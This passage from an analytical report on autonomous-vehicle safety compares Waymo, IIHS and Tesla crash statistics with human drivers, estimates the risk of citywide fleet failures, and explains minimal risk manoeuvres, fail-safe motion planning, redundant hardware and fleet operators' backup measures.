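Waymo reported the rates and reductions, and the counts and intervals come from a standard calculation on those figures that treats the human benchmark as exact. Waymo had reported almost the same reductions in injury and airbag crashes 100 million miles earlier, at about 170 million miles.

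The last row depends on only three crashes, and that number could rise because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report. But even six crashes would be a 90% reduction.

Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where its cars have had none. By the rule of three, the expected number of such crashes could still be as high as three, at 95% confidence, because a fleet that would have three on average has about a 5% chance of having none (*e*⁻³).

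Human drivers would have had about 10 serious-injury crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Los Angeles, so the reduction there is at least 70%. They would have had about 3.6 in Austin, where the reduction could be as small as 16%. They would have had only 1.9 in Atlanta. Because that is below three, the absence of serious-injury crashes there does not yet show that Waymo is safer than human drivers on this measure.

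### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published the main independent study in July 2026. Its researchers read federal reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the police-reportable rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

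The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because police-reportable crashes include many that only damage a vehicle, but the gap is a reason not to quote a single reduction for all crashes.

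In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). These results also weaken the suspicion that robotaxis avoid blame by braking so abruptly that other drivers hit them.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reached a similar result for automated driving systems (ADS) without using mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human-driven cars.

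Jang's work also shows that statistics about driverless cars in America are mostly about one company, Waymo. Of the 456 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that operators reported as involving no driver or operator of any kind, 455 involved Waymo. Waymo still accounted for 79% of the total after adding crashes of cars that their operators listed as having a remote operator, as Cruise did.

### Is the comparison fair?

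The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it includes them because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and because nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover. That is reasonable, but it means a car could beat the benchmark without driving as safely as a sober, attentive driver.

The benchmark also includes old cars that lack modern safety equipment. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims and found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were 86% and 90% compared with newer human-driven cars. Better equipment therefore explains very little of the difference.

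People do not report every crash to police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers accordingly. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the rates of airbag or serious-injury crashes for underreporting.

Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes. The resulting human injury rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. If the true human rate in San Francisco were half of Waymo's estimate, the city's 90% reduction would become 80%. The comparison does not adjust for time of day. The results do not apply to motorways, which the comparison excludes, or to snowy conditions, which are rare in all of the cities.

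Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars have no passengers to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. In the crashes that Jang compared for severity, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, against 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

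Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag comparison is the stronger answer because it shows an equally large reduction and does not depend on who was in the car.

Empty driving also matters because passengers care about the risk of a trip. In an article that Fortune (2026) quoted, David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative objected that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. He wrote before the IIHS study, which also measured crashes per mile. If 40% of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be 1.12 per million, still 70% below the human rate. A robotaxi ride could still add risk if it replaced a train journey.

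Traffic deaths are too rare to settle whether driving is safer without a human. Americans suffer a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles, so about three would be normal over the distance Waymo has driven, and even zero would be borderline evidence of greater safety. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test fatal crashes separately, and counts them with serious injuries. It points to its own simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are promising, but they can't replace data from real roads.

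A final objection is that Waymo is assessing itself, since Kusano and several of his co-authors work there. Waymo answers that the study passed peer review, the crash reports are public, and anyone can download its data and repeat the analysis. The IIHS result is the best reason to believe the general finding, but IIHS also relied on Waymo's mileage data, and operators write the crash descriptions. In 18 of the 241 injury crashes that Jang checked, the description didn't mention the injury, and Jang's language model classified the crash as too minor to report. Kusano's comparison is less exposed to this problem because it uses the injury field on the federal form.

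### Cars with a supervisor on board

Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin with an employee on board to supervise. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla says an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would mean its robotaxis crash about four times as often. NHTSA estimates one crash every 500,000 miles, which would make the difference more than eightfold.

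Neither ratio is reliable. Robotaxi operators have to report very minor contacts, while the NHTSA estimate covers only crashes that reach the police. If the 22% that IIHS found across the industry applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 reported crashes would count toward an estimate like NHTSA's. The NHTSA estimate also counts a collision between two cars as one crash, even though it includes the miles driven by both. Waymo puts the national rate at 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, which would be about 2.6 vehicles over the distance Tesla drove.

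Three crashes against an expected 2.6 is no evidence that Tesla's crash rate differs from the human rate. With so few crashes, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the human rate to more than three times it. The share of Tesla's crashes that are minor may also differ from the industry's. Outsiders can't check this because, as Electrek reported, Tesla redacts every crash description in the federal data. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) adds that Tesla amended one report five months late to say that the crash had put someone in hospital.

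Even complete reports would not show what the supervisors contributed. Tesla and Waymo use different software and sensors, which could entirely explain a difference in their crash rates. The crash count for supervised cars also reflects the car and supervisor together, including any failures the supervisor caught or missed. Tesla began offering some rides without a supervisor in January 2026. If it published the mileage and crashes for rides with and without supervisors, the two could eventually be compared within one company.

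*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human-driven cars. But companies use cars with safety drivers to test unfinished software, so the safety drivers may still prevent crashes. To measure their effect, a company would have to run the same software on the same routes with and without them.

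### Why averages say little about cascades

Waymo's mileage is good evidence about ordinary crashes because what happens on one mile is almost independent of what happens on the next. Whether one car brakes in time in Phoenix has almost no bearing on whether another does in Los Angeles. A blackout presents the whole fleet with the same problem at once, so 800 cars in one outage are closer to one independent observation than to 800.

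Crash counts also leave out much of the harm a stoppage can cause. To match police records, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. The figures therefore include a driver who runs into the back of a stalled Waymo, but not one who swerves around it and hits a cyclist. They also omit harm from delays, such as when a stalled car makes an ambulance arrive 40 minutes late.

A short record without failures is weak evidence that citywide failures are rare. Suppose driverless fleets have run for a total of 5 city-years (one city-year is one fleet operating in one city for a year) without a citywide failure. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6 failures per city per year, at 95% confidence.

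| Citywide failures in 5 city-years | Best estimate per city per year | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reported that Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities. At 0.6 failures per city per year, a company in 15 cities would have nine failures a year.

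Even these limits are too optimistic if cities share a cause of failure, such as one software version, because 15 clean city-years may then amount to little more than one year of evidence. The fleet also changes while the evidence accumulates, and coping with 200 robotaxis in a blackout is not evidence that a city can cope with 2,000.

### Do the crashes prevented outweigh the rare failures?

Waymo estimates that its cars, at 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or roughly 45 a year. The stoppages so far look minor by comparison, even though a long ambulance delay can kill. A mass failure once every ten years would have to do as much harm as 450 serious-injury crashes to cancel out this benefit. On this view, keeping human drivers until stoppages are impossible would cause more deaths than it prevented.

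A fault that makes cars drive badly could be worse than one that makes them stop. Suppose an update raised the whole fleet's rate of serious-injury crashes to ten times the human rate, and the company took a week to notice. The fleet would have about eight such crashes that week, which would cancel roughly ten weeks of Waymo's estimated safety gain. The crashes would be a disaster for the people involved, but over the year the fleet would still have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance.

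The opposing argument is that as fleets grow, the harm from stoppages may rise faster than the number of crashes prevented. Crashes prevented rise roughly in line with miles driven, but stalled cars block each other and eventually close junctions. If stoppages now do as much harm each year as one serious-injury crash, and this harm grows with the square of the fleet's size, a fleet five times as large would prevent 225 such crashes a year and do harm equal to 25. At 45 times today's size, or about 180,000 cars, the harm would equal the benefit. The squared relationship is a guess, and the harm must level off once a city is completely jammed, but no published data rule out this kind of growth.

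For Waymo at its present size, the first position has much better support. Its crash reductions remain substantial after every correction above, and the known stoppages have done far less harm than those reductions have prevented. We can't conclude the same about companies that don't publish their mileage, or about a fleet many times larger.

To decide between the positions, researchers would need a record of every mass stoppage, including the number of cars in service, where and for how long cars stopped, which emergency vehicles they delayed and what happened to the patients. Records from fleets of different sizes would show whether the harm grows faster than the fleet. Records of small backlogs that cleared by themselves would be especially useful because these happen more often than full outages. Every operator would also have to publish its driverless mileage, since IIHS says the current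 reporting system gives no practical way to keep comparing robotaxis with human drivers as services grow.

For a company to show from its operating record alone that citywide failures happen less than once a decade in each city, it would need 30 city-years without such a failure. A company in 15 cities could accumulate those city-years in two years if its cities failed independently, but it would need up to 30 years if they all failed together.

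## How can a vehicle reach safety when nobody can take over?

Proof would take thirty city-years, so engineers also try to show in advance that a single vehicle can handle a fault by itself. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, a Level 3 driver may be asleep, and a remote assistant can't reach a car whose data link has failed. In these cases, the car must choose the least dangerous place it can still reach and drive there without hitting anyone, using whatever hardware still works.

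### Four responses to a fault

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some are faults or sudden hazards within the operational design domain, such as a failed power supply or flash ice. Others arise when the car reaches the edge of that domain, or when something happens that its designers never considered. The reason determines what the car can still do.

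| Response | What must still work | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at lower speed or with fewer functions | Nearly everything | A second fault before the trip ends |
| Leave the road at the next exit and park | Sensing, steering and brakes for several minutes | Driving slowly among fast traffic |
| Pull onto the shoulder | Sensing, steering and brakes for perhaps half a minute | Crossing a lane, then standing beside fast traffic |
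| Stop in lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in lane, for about 10 seconds | Other vehicles hitting the car or getting stuck behind it |

A car that has lost one of its two power supplies can drive normally but has no spare, so it might finish a short trip at reduced speed. Engineers call this degraded driving, or "limping". A car that has lost most of its sensors may only be able to brake in its lane.

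A minimal risk condition is the least risky state that the car can reach in the circumstances. Kröger and Brettin stress that this state need not be safe.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane just beyond the crest of a hill, where drivers behind can first see it from 150 metres away. A driver approaches at 130 km/h, takes 2 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². She needs about 181 metres to stop, so she hits the car at nearly 70 km/h. If the faulty car had kept moving at 60 km/h, she would have needed a gap of about 70 metres to slow to its speed without hitting it.

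Kröger and Brettin point out that a damaged car limping to a safer place could swerve into the next lane and end up somewhere worse. A car that moves off after standing still for a while may also surprise drivers who expect it to stay put. Stopping in lane is usually less dangerous on city streets, where the difference in speed between the stopped car and other traffic is smaller.

Junctions are an exception. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) treats a full stop as a safe state in a city only if the car doesn't have to cross other lanes. A car might enter a junction 14 metres wide at 30 km/h and detect a fault when its front is 3 metres in. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after about 9 metres, with its whole length in the path of crossing traffic. If it keeps going, it clears the junction in less than 2 seconds.

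A stationary car can also cause harm without a collision. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as designed, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026 a robotaxi in the same city reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting. It obstructed an emergency medical crew until first responders steered it out of the way. The collection shows how stops cause harm but not how often, because nobody reports the stops that cause no trouble.

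### How long and where

Kröger and Brettin cite a 2021 paper by Magnus Gyllenhammar and colleagues, who judge a stopping strategy by how often the car stops, how risky its position is, and how quickly somebody resolves the situation. Invented figures show why the speed of resolution matters. If each minute in a motorway lane carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, and each minute on the shoulder a 1 in 50,000 chance, two minutes in the lane would carry a risk of about 1 in 500. An hour on the shoulder waiting for a recovery truck would carry a risk of about 1 in 830, so the long wait would offset most of the benefit of a position that is 50 times safer per minute.

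Measured figures are scarce. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, cite 2024 research by Lee and colleagues showing that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the car stops affect safety after a fault. Kröger and Brettin describe their ranking of stopping places as illustrative. They worked through five of their reasons in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, which is a good way to find complications but can't measure risk. There is little doubt that a shoulder is usually safer than a live motorway lane, but how much safer depends on the road, the traffic and how long the vehicle waits.

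Deciding when to stop involves a similar compromise. A car that stops at the first sign of trouble may stop in a tunnel when it could have reached the exit, but a car that continues may suffer a second fault on the way. If a weakened car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its brakes or steering each minute, a three-minute drive to an exit carries a risk of about 1 in 333. Under the invented collision figures above, that is more than the risk of two minutes in the lane, so a car this badly damaged should stop sooner. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 a minute, driving to the exit is clearly better.

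### Always keeping a way out

In fail-safe planning, a car keeps a checked escape path ready at all times, because if it waits for a fault before looking for a safe stop, there may be none left. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Magdici and Althoff) presents an early version in which the planner always maintains an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a stop. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) extends the method and tests it in a BMW.

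The ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what other road users will most probably do. A separate checker then calculates every place those road users could legally reach over the next few seconds, including unlikely ones. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still escape by braking or swerving, and tries to attach an escape path there. If it succeeds, the car may follow the proposed path as far as that point. By then the car will normally have found a newer plan with a later escape. If the checker fails, the car keeps its previous plan, which already includes an escape path.

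The condition for accepting a plan is short. Let *x*(*t*) be the car's position and speed at time *t*. Let *C*(*t*) be all the states in which the car touches nothing, whatever legal moves others have made by then. Let *S*(*t*) be the states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing in a parking bay. The checker accepts a plan that ends at time *T* only if

*x*(*t*) is in *C*(*t*) for every *t* from now until *T*, and *x*(*T*) is in *S*(*T*).

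The first half rules out a collision along the way. The second half is needed because a plan can avoid collisions for five seconds and still leave the car travelling at 100 km/h a metre from a wall.

This example applies the rule with the speed, braking limit and reaction time from Pek and Althoff's tests. A car on a one-way street approaches a blind bend at 50 km/h and can see 40 metres of clear road. It needs 28.3 metres to stop, and it makes a new plan every quarter of a second, during which it travels 3.5 metres. In this example, the car doesn't see any farther along the road as it moves forward.

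| Time | Clear road ahead | Clear road left after another 0.25 s at 50 km/h | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40.0 m | 36.5 m | Continue |
| 0.25 s | 36.5 m | 33.1 m | Continue |
| 0.5 s | 33.1 m | 29.6 m | Continue |
| 0.75 s | 29.6 m | 26.1 m, less than it needs to stop | Reject the new plan and follow the stored stop |

The car stops about 1.3 metres before the end of the road it has checked. If the bend clears while the car is braking, the checker can accept a new plan, and the passenger feels only a brief slowdown.

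### Why the car never runs out of plans

This method has a property called recursive feasibility, which means that if the car has an acceptable plan at one step, it will also have one at the next. The car starts out parked, and staying parked is an acceptable plan. At each step after that, either the checker accepts a new plan or the car continues with the rest of the old one, so the car always has an acceptable plan.

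The old plan must remain valid for this to work, and it does because the checker had already allowed for every legal move by others. A quarter of a second later, they have made one of those moves, so the places they can still reach lie within the region the old plan avoided. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly proves this property for a newer planner by shifting the previous plan forward one step and showing that it still meets the conditions.

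Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they gave it a bad planner that chose random speeds and steered from side to side. The car accelerated towards a foam dummy car at about 10 m/s without reacting, until the stored escape path took over and stopped it in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the shoulder. The calculations took less than 40 milliseconds. These tests show that a real car can follow such escape paths, and that the checker can keep the car safe even with a bad planner. They are weaker evidence about sensing, because the researchers simulated the moving vehicle in the car's software.

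### What the guarantee assumes

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the result "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. This guarantee is limited and depends on several assumptions.

The sensors must detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, and the software must have an accurate estimate of how far off its measurements could be. A car can follow a path that avoids every object on its list and still run over a person whose position is recorded wrongly, as in the Cruise pull-over. The brakes must also work as well as the calculation assumes. If the road is icy and neither the planner nor the checker allows for ice, both will overestimate how quickly the car can stop.

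The assumption about other road users matters most when the car stops. The checker ignores vehicles behind the car in the same lane because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. It could therefore approve a stop just beyond the crest of a motorway hill, where a driver coming from behind could crash into the car and be legally at fault. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision when others don't behave as modelled.

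Finally, the car must be able to stay where it stops. *CIAO* (2020), which proves recursive feasibility for another planner, states this requirement and gives a shoulder or a parking space as examples of suitable places. Designers have to choose these places because the proof cannot determine them. If they count a live lane or the middle of a junction as a safe final state, the proof will still be valid and the car will stop there. Excluding junctions means that the car will enter one only when it has a verified way out.

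The guarantee is still useful because it replaces a vague promise to drive safely with a list of assumptions that a regulator can examine one by one. It protects best against bad planning, but much less against bad sensing or other people's mistakes.

### Hardware that keeps working

An escape path is useless if the car can't steer along it. When power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still steer and brake using their own strength, but a driverless car needs a built-in backup.

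A fail-operational design normally includes a second computer, which takes over if the first stops responding or produces invalid commands. Each computer needs its own power supply and wiring, or one short circuit could disable both. The brakes and steering need duplicate motors and controls. Mercedes-Benz built redundant braking and steering into Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, according to Zheng and colleagues. The vehicle should also have different types of sensors, because fog that blocks a camera's view affects radar much less, and darkness doesn't affect lidar.

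Ferreira and Fallahi argue that the hardware a car needs depends on what it must do after a fault. If it has to reach an exit 3 km away at 60 km/h, its sensors, computer and steering must work for another three minutes. If it only has to stop in its lane from 110 km/h, it needs less than 8 seconds of braking at 4 m/s², and a backup much simpler than a full duplicate is enough. A manufacturer can therefore save money by relying on in-lane stops, but this shifts some of the risk to the people driving behind.

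The backup can also be simpler than the system it protects. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposes a "Supervisor" that checks the output of a complex planner while the car is driving, and demonstrates it on an autonomous race car. Developers would build the Supervisor to ASIL D, the strictest level in the main safety standard for car electronics. They could then update the planner often, or use machine learning in it, without proving that each new version is safe by itself. The Supervisor needs as much care as any other last line of defence, because an error in it could let a dangerous plan through.

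Zheng and colleagues describe an even simpler backup, the "Blind Safe Stop", which uses only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors and so works without any view of the road. Other researchers tested it in 2020 for a blackout in which the car loses all external positioning. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings shouldn't be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, because any manoeuvre might happen to end in a safe place.

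A designer could partly answer this objection by storing the last verified escape path on the backup computer. The car would follow the path without sensor data, but the checker would have tested it against every legal move by other road users just before the sensors failed. The path would be verified only for the period the checker covers. Pek and Althoff's checker covered 5 seconds, which is long enough to stop from about 68 km/h when braking at 4 m/s², but not from motorway speed.

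### Checking the operational design domain

A car is less likely to need an emergency stop if it detects worsening conditions early, which it can do by continually comparing its measurements with the limits of its operational design domain. Ferreira and Fallahi cite work by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that links these checks to degraded driving, so that the car restricts its driving before its normal performance becomes unsafe.

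In fog, for example, a car's safe speed depends on how far its sensors can see. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 174 metres to stop from 130 km/h. If its sensors can see only 60 metres, it should drive no faster than about 75 km/h. At 20 metres the limit is about 41 km/h, which is dangerously slow on a motorway, so the car has to respond while visibility is still falling and take an exit before it gets that low.

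A fault can also narrow the conditions in which a car can drive safely. Kröger and Brettin describe a 2018 proposal for a restricted operational design domain, within which a damaged car may continue. For example, a car that loses its long-range radar might still be fit for dry city streets at 50 km/h. This gives the first response in the table a definite limit, because the restricted domain specifies which roads and speeds the car may still use.

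Such checks cover only conditions that designers listed and the car can measure. Ice is hard to detect until the tyres slip, and Waymo's cars drove into floodwater even though they seem to have detected it. Faults also often develop gradually. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a sensor that drifts out of calibration, which can make the car react late or switch back and forth between normal and emergency driving. Separate thresholds help reduce this switching. For instance, a car might slow down when visibility falls below 100 metres and speed up again only when it rises above 130 metres.

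Kröger and Brettin suggest a stricter use of the domain. If stopping on a stretch of road would be unacceptably dangerous, perhaps the car shouldn't drive there, even if it can handle the stretch when everything works. This rule might exclude a long bridge with fast traffic and no shoulder. It would make some useful routes unavailable, but, as in fail-safe planning, the car would enter a stretch only if it had an acceptable way to stop.

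### Why two channels can fail together

Suppose a car has two channels, each with its own computer and power supply, and either can bring the car to a safe stop. If each channel fails on one trip in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both would fail on only one trip in 100 million.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a bug in shared software or water in a shared connector. Each channel fails on one trip in 10,000, so a shared cause disables both on one trip in 200,000. Independent double failures add almost nothing to this. The car loses both channels about 500 times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

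| Design | Trips per complete failure |
|---|---|
| One channel | 10,000 |
| Two independent channels | 100 million |
| Two channels, 5% of failures shared | 200,000 |
| Three channels, with the same 5% disabling all three | 200,000 |
| Two channels, each twice as reliable, 5% shared | 400,000 |
| Two channels, 1% shared | 1 million |

If the channels failed independently, a fleet that makes 400,000 trips a week would have a complete failure about once every five years. If the channels shared 5% of their failures, the fleet would have two complete failures a week.

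The table also shows that money is best spent on reducing shared causes of failure. A third identical channel barely helps, and making both channels twice as reliable only halves the rate of complete failures. Cutting the shared causes from 5% to 1% divides that rate by five. Kröger and Brettin draw the same lesson from nuclear power, where adding components was not enough to make vital safety systems extremely reliable. Those systems also need diversity, such as emergency generators with diesel engines of different designs.

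Diversity doesn't prevent every shared failure. Two teams can write separate software and still make the same mistake if they work from the same specification or map. Heavy snow can cover both a camera and a lidar at once. The 5% figure is invented, and a manufacturer would struggle to measure the true share because shared failures are rare and often have causes nobody anticipated.

A backup can also fail unnoticed before anyone needs it. If the car tests its second channel only once every 100 trips, about 50 trips will have passed since the last test on average, so the channel has roughly a 0.5% chance of having already failed. Even if the two channels share no causes of failure, both would then be out of action on about one trip in 2 million instead of one in 100 million. A self-test before each trip would reduce this risk and cost much less than a third computer.

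The car must also select which channel to use. If two computers disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. With three, the car can follow the majority, but two that share a bug will outvote the one that works. Zheng and colleagues warn that this switching logic adds complexity and new ways to fail, which researchers studying planning software tend to neglect.

### The price of caution

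Extra hardware adds cost and weight, and each added part can break down. Public figures on the cost are poor. Ferreira and Fallahi looked for savings in an invented Level 4 design without letting any version fall below its safety requirements, and the best version cut the modelled cost by 5.55%. They found few parts they could simply remove, and most of the acceptable savings came from moving or combining functions. Because the cost and performance figures were synthetic, the result illustrates a method but doesn't show what a real robotaxi could save.

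False alarms may be a bigger problem. A monitor that checks for faults 20 times a second and wrongly reports a fault in one of every million checks would raise a false alarm about every 14 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would have about 720 false alarms a day, compared with one real fault a day if real faults occurred once in 10,000 hours. If every alarm stopped the car in its lane, the monitor could easily cause more crashes than the faults it was meant to catch.

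If the car responded only to alarms lasting at least half a second, it would ignore many brief errors, but at 110 km/h it would travel another 15 metres before responding to a real fault. That delay would matter little for a worn sensor but a lot for failing brakes, so its length should depend on the type of fault.

Pek and Althoff measured needless interventions by applying their checker to recordings of a person driving in heavy traffic around Munich. They reported on the one drive out of four with the most interventions. In 101 of 6,157 checks, the checker found no new escape path and would have triggered the stored one. Pek and Althoff judged 47 of these interventions justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead. The other 54, or 0.87% of all checks, were needless. Most came from right-of-way rules that the software didn't yet include. In one situation, a car turned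 into a parking area that was missing from the map, and the software assumed that the car could drive anywhere.

Those 54 checks took up about 12 seconds of a roughly 23-minute drive. The longest needless intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%, so passengers might hardly have noticed. This suggests that a strict checker doesn't have to make a car undrivable. But the test covered one 17 km route, and a driver close behind might notice a sudden 30% slowdown more than the passengers would.

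Designers can also choose how gentle the escape path is. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* explains that making the manoeuvre more comfortable also makes the car more likely to need it. At 50 km/h, a car that plans to brake at 4 m/s² needs 28 metres of checked road. If it plans to brake at 8 m/s², it needs only 16 metres, so it can wait longer for its view to improve. It would interrupt the trip less often, but with harder braking each time.

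Some newer planners avoid part of this choice by preparing for several outcomes at once. Zheng and colleagues describe a situation in which a neighbouring car may or may not cut in. The planner finds an initial stretch of driving that suits both possibilities, and commits to braking or continuing only when the neighbour's intention becomes clear. This can prevent needless braking. However, the calculation needed grows quickly with the number of road users and possible outcomes, and the plan covers only the outcomes the planner includes.

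On a quiet street, a car can slow down on weak evidence of a fault, because a needless slowdown delays it by only a few seconds. A needless stop in a fast motorway lane could kill someone, so unless the car is about to lose its brakes or steering, it should first slow down moderately and move towards the shoulder while it checks whether the alarm is real.

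## What backup must a fleet operator provide, and what do the rules require?

A car that has stopped safely by itself may still need an answer, an instruction or a tow, and in a large outage hundreds of cars can need such help within the same hour. The operator can help most before the cars stop. Each measure below interrupts a different step in the sequence from the first fault to a blocked street.

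| Measure | What it prevents | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Local decisions without a network | A lost connection causing a stop in traffic | Aviation |
| Second communications path | One network's failure cutting off every car | Telecoms outages |
| Spare remote staff | A surge of requests becoming a queue | Calculation only |
| Triage of requests | A queue holding up an ambulance | Calculation only |
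| Early suspension and staged parking | More cars driving into the outage | Power grids and aviation |
| Staged updates with rollback | One software fault reaching every car | Cloud computing |
| Retrieval crews | A dead car blocking a lane for hours | Robotaxi outages |
| Direct emergency line | A dispatcher waiting on hold | Robotaxi outages |
| Staged restart | A second surge when service returns | Data centres and power grids |
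| Drills | Discovering a flaw in the plan during a disaster | Airports and data centres |

Robotaxi operators already use several of these measures, but none appears to have published a test of how they work together when a whole fleet needs help.

### When the network fails

If the cars in Wuhan stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's computers, a better plan for a lost connection would have kept most of them out of the traffic lanes. Aviation has had such plans for decades. An airliner that loses its radio in cloud over the United States normally keeps to its last assigned route, so controllers know where it will go and can move other aircraft out of its way. Large military drones fly a pre-programmed route if their link fails.

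A robotaxi that loses its connection could drive to a parking place stored in its memory. It shouldn't finish a 40-minute trip, because without a link it can't get help with a confusing scene or be told to avoid a fire. But if 100 cars lose their connection together and each heads for the nearest bay, several may arrive at the same one. The operator could prevent this by reserving a different bay for each car while the link still works, and updating the reservations every few minutes. This is only a proposal, but it would apply the idea of an always-ready escape path to the whole fleet.

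A second communications path helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Two SIM cards from different mobile companies protect against a fault at one company, but a long power cut can disable both companies' masts. Operators also need a separate path for their engineers. When a configuration error shut down the Canadian network Rogers in July 2022, the company's engineers relied on the same network to find the fault and talk to each other, which slowed the repair.

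A slow satellite link could serve as the backup path, because it doesn't need to carry video. An instruction to park might take 200 bytes, so sending it to 1,000 cars would take 0.2 megabytes, about as much data as one car's video uses in a third of a second at 5 megabits a second.

### Staying ahead of the queue

Extra remote staff are useful only if they can start within minutes. In the earlier example of 800 cars among dark traffic signals, staff called in from home would arrive after the backlog had formed. The operator would need people already at their desks, such as customer service agents also trained as remote assistants. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives industry guidance on training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants. Cities can share spare staff during a local blackout, but a software fault that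 affects every city at once would use up the reserve everywhere.

Triage means answering the most urgent requests first. In the same example, the 440 waiting cars each wait about 4.9 minutes if the assistants answer them in order. Suppose a tenth of the requests come from cars that are blocking a bus or an ambulance. If assistants always take those first, they answer them almost immediately, and the other cars wait about 5.4 minutes. The urgent requests are hard to identify, because a stopped car may not detect that an ambulance is stuck four vehicles behind it. Dispatchers do know, so their information has to reach the people who sort the requests.

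Early suspension helps more than triage because it keeps the queue from forming. Power companies use a harsher version called load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid. The US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout of August 2003 concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented it. Nobody made the cut, and about 50 million people lost power. Air traffic managers use a gentler version when a storm closes an airport, holding flights bound for it on the ground because waiting there is safer than circling.

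The operator has to choose a warning sign that appears before the assistants fall behind. In the 70-assistant example, waiting times stay near zero until requests reach 140 a minute, then grow quickly, so a manager who watches waiting times learns of the problem too late. If the service instead stopped taking new passengers at 100 requests a minute, it would act while the assistants could still keep up. A false alarm would do little harm. If 800 cars each start two trips an hour, a ten-minute pause postpones about 270 trips.

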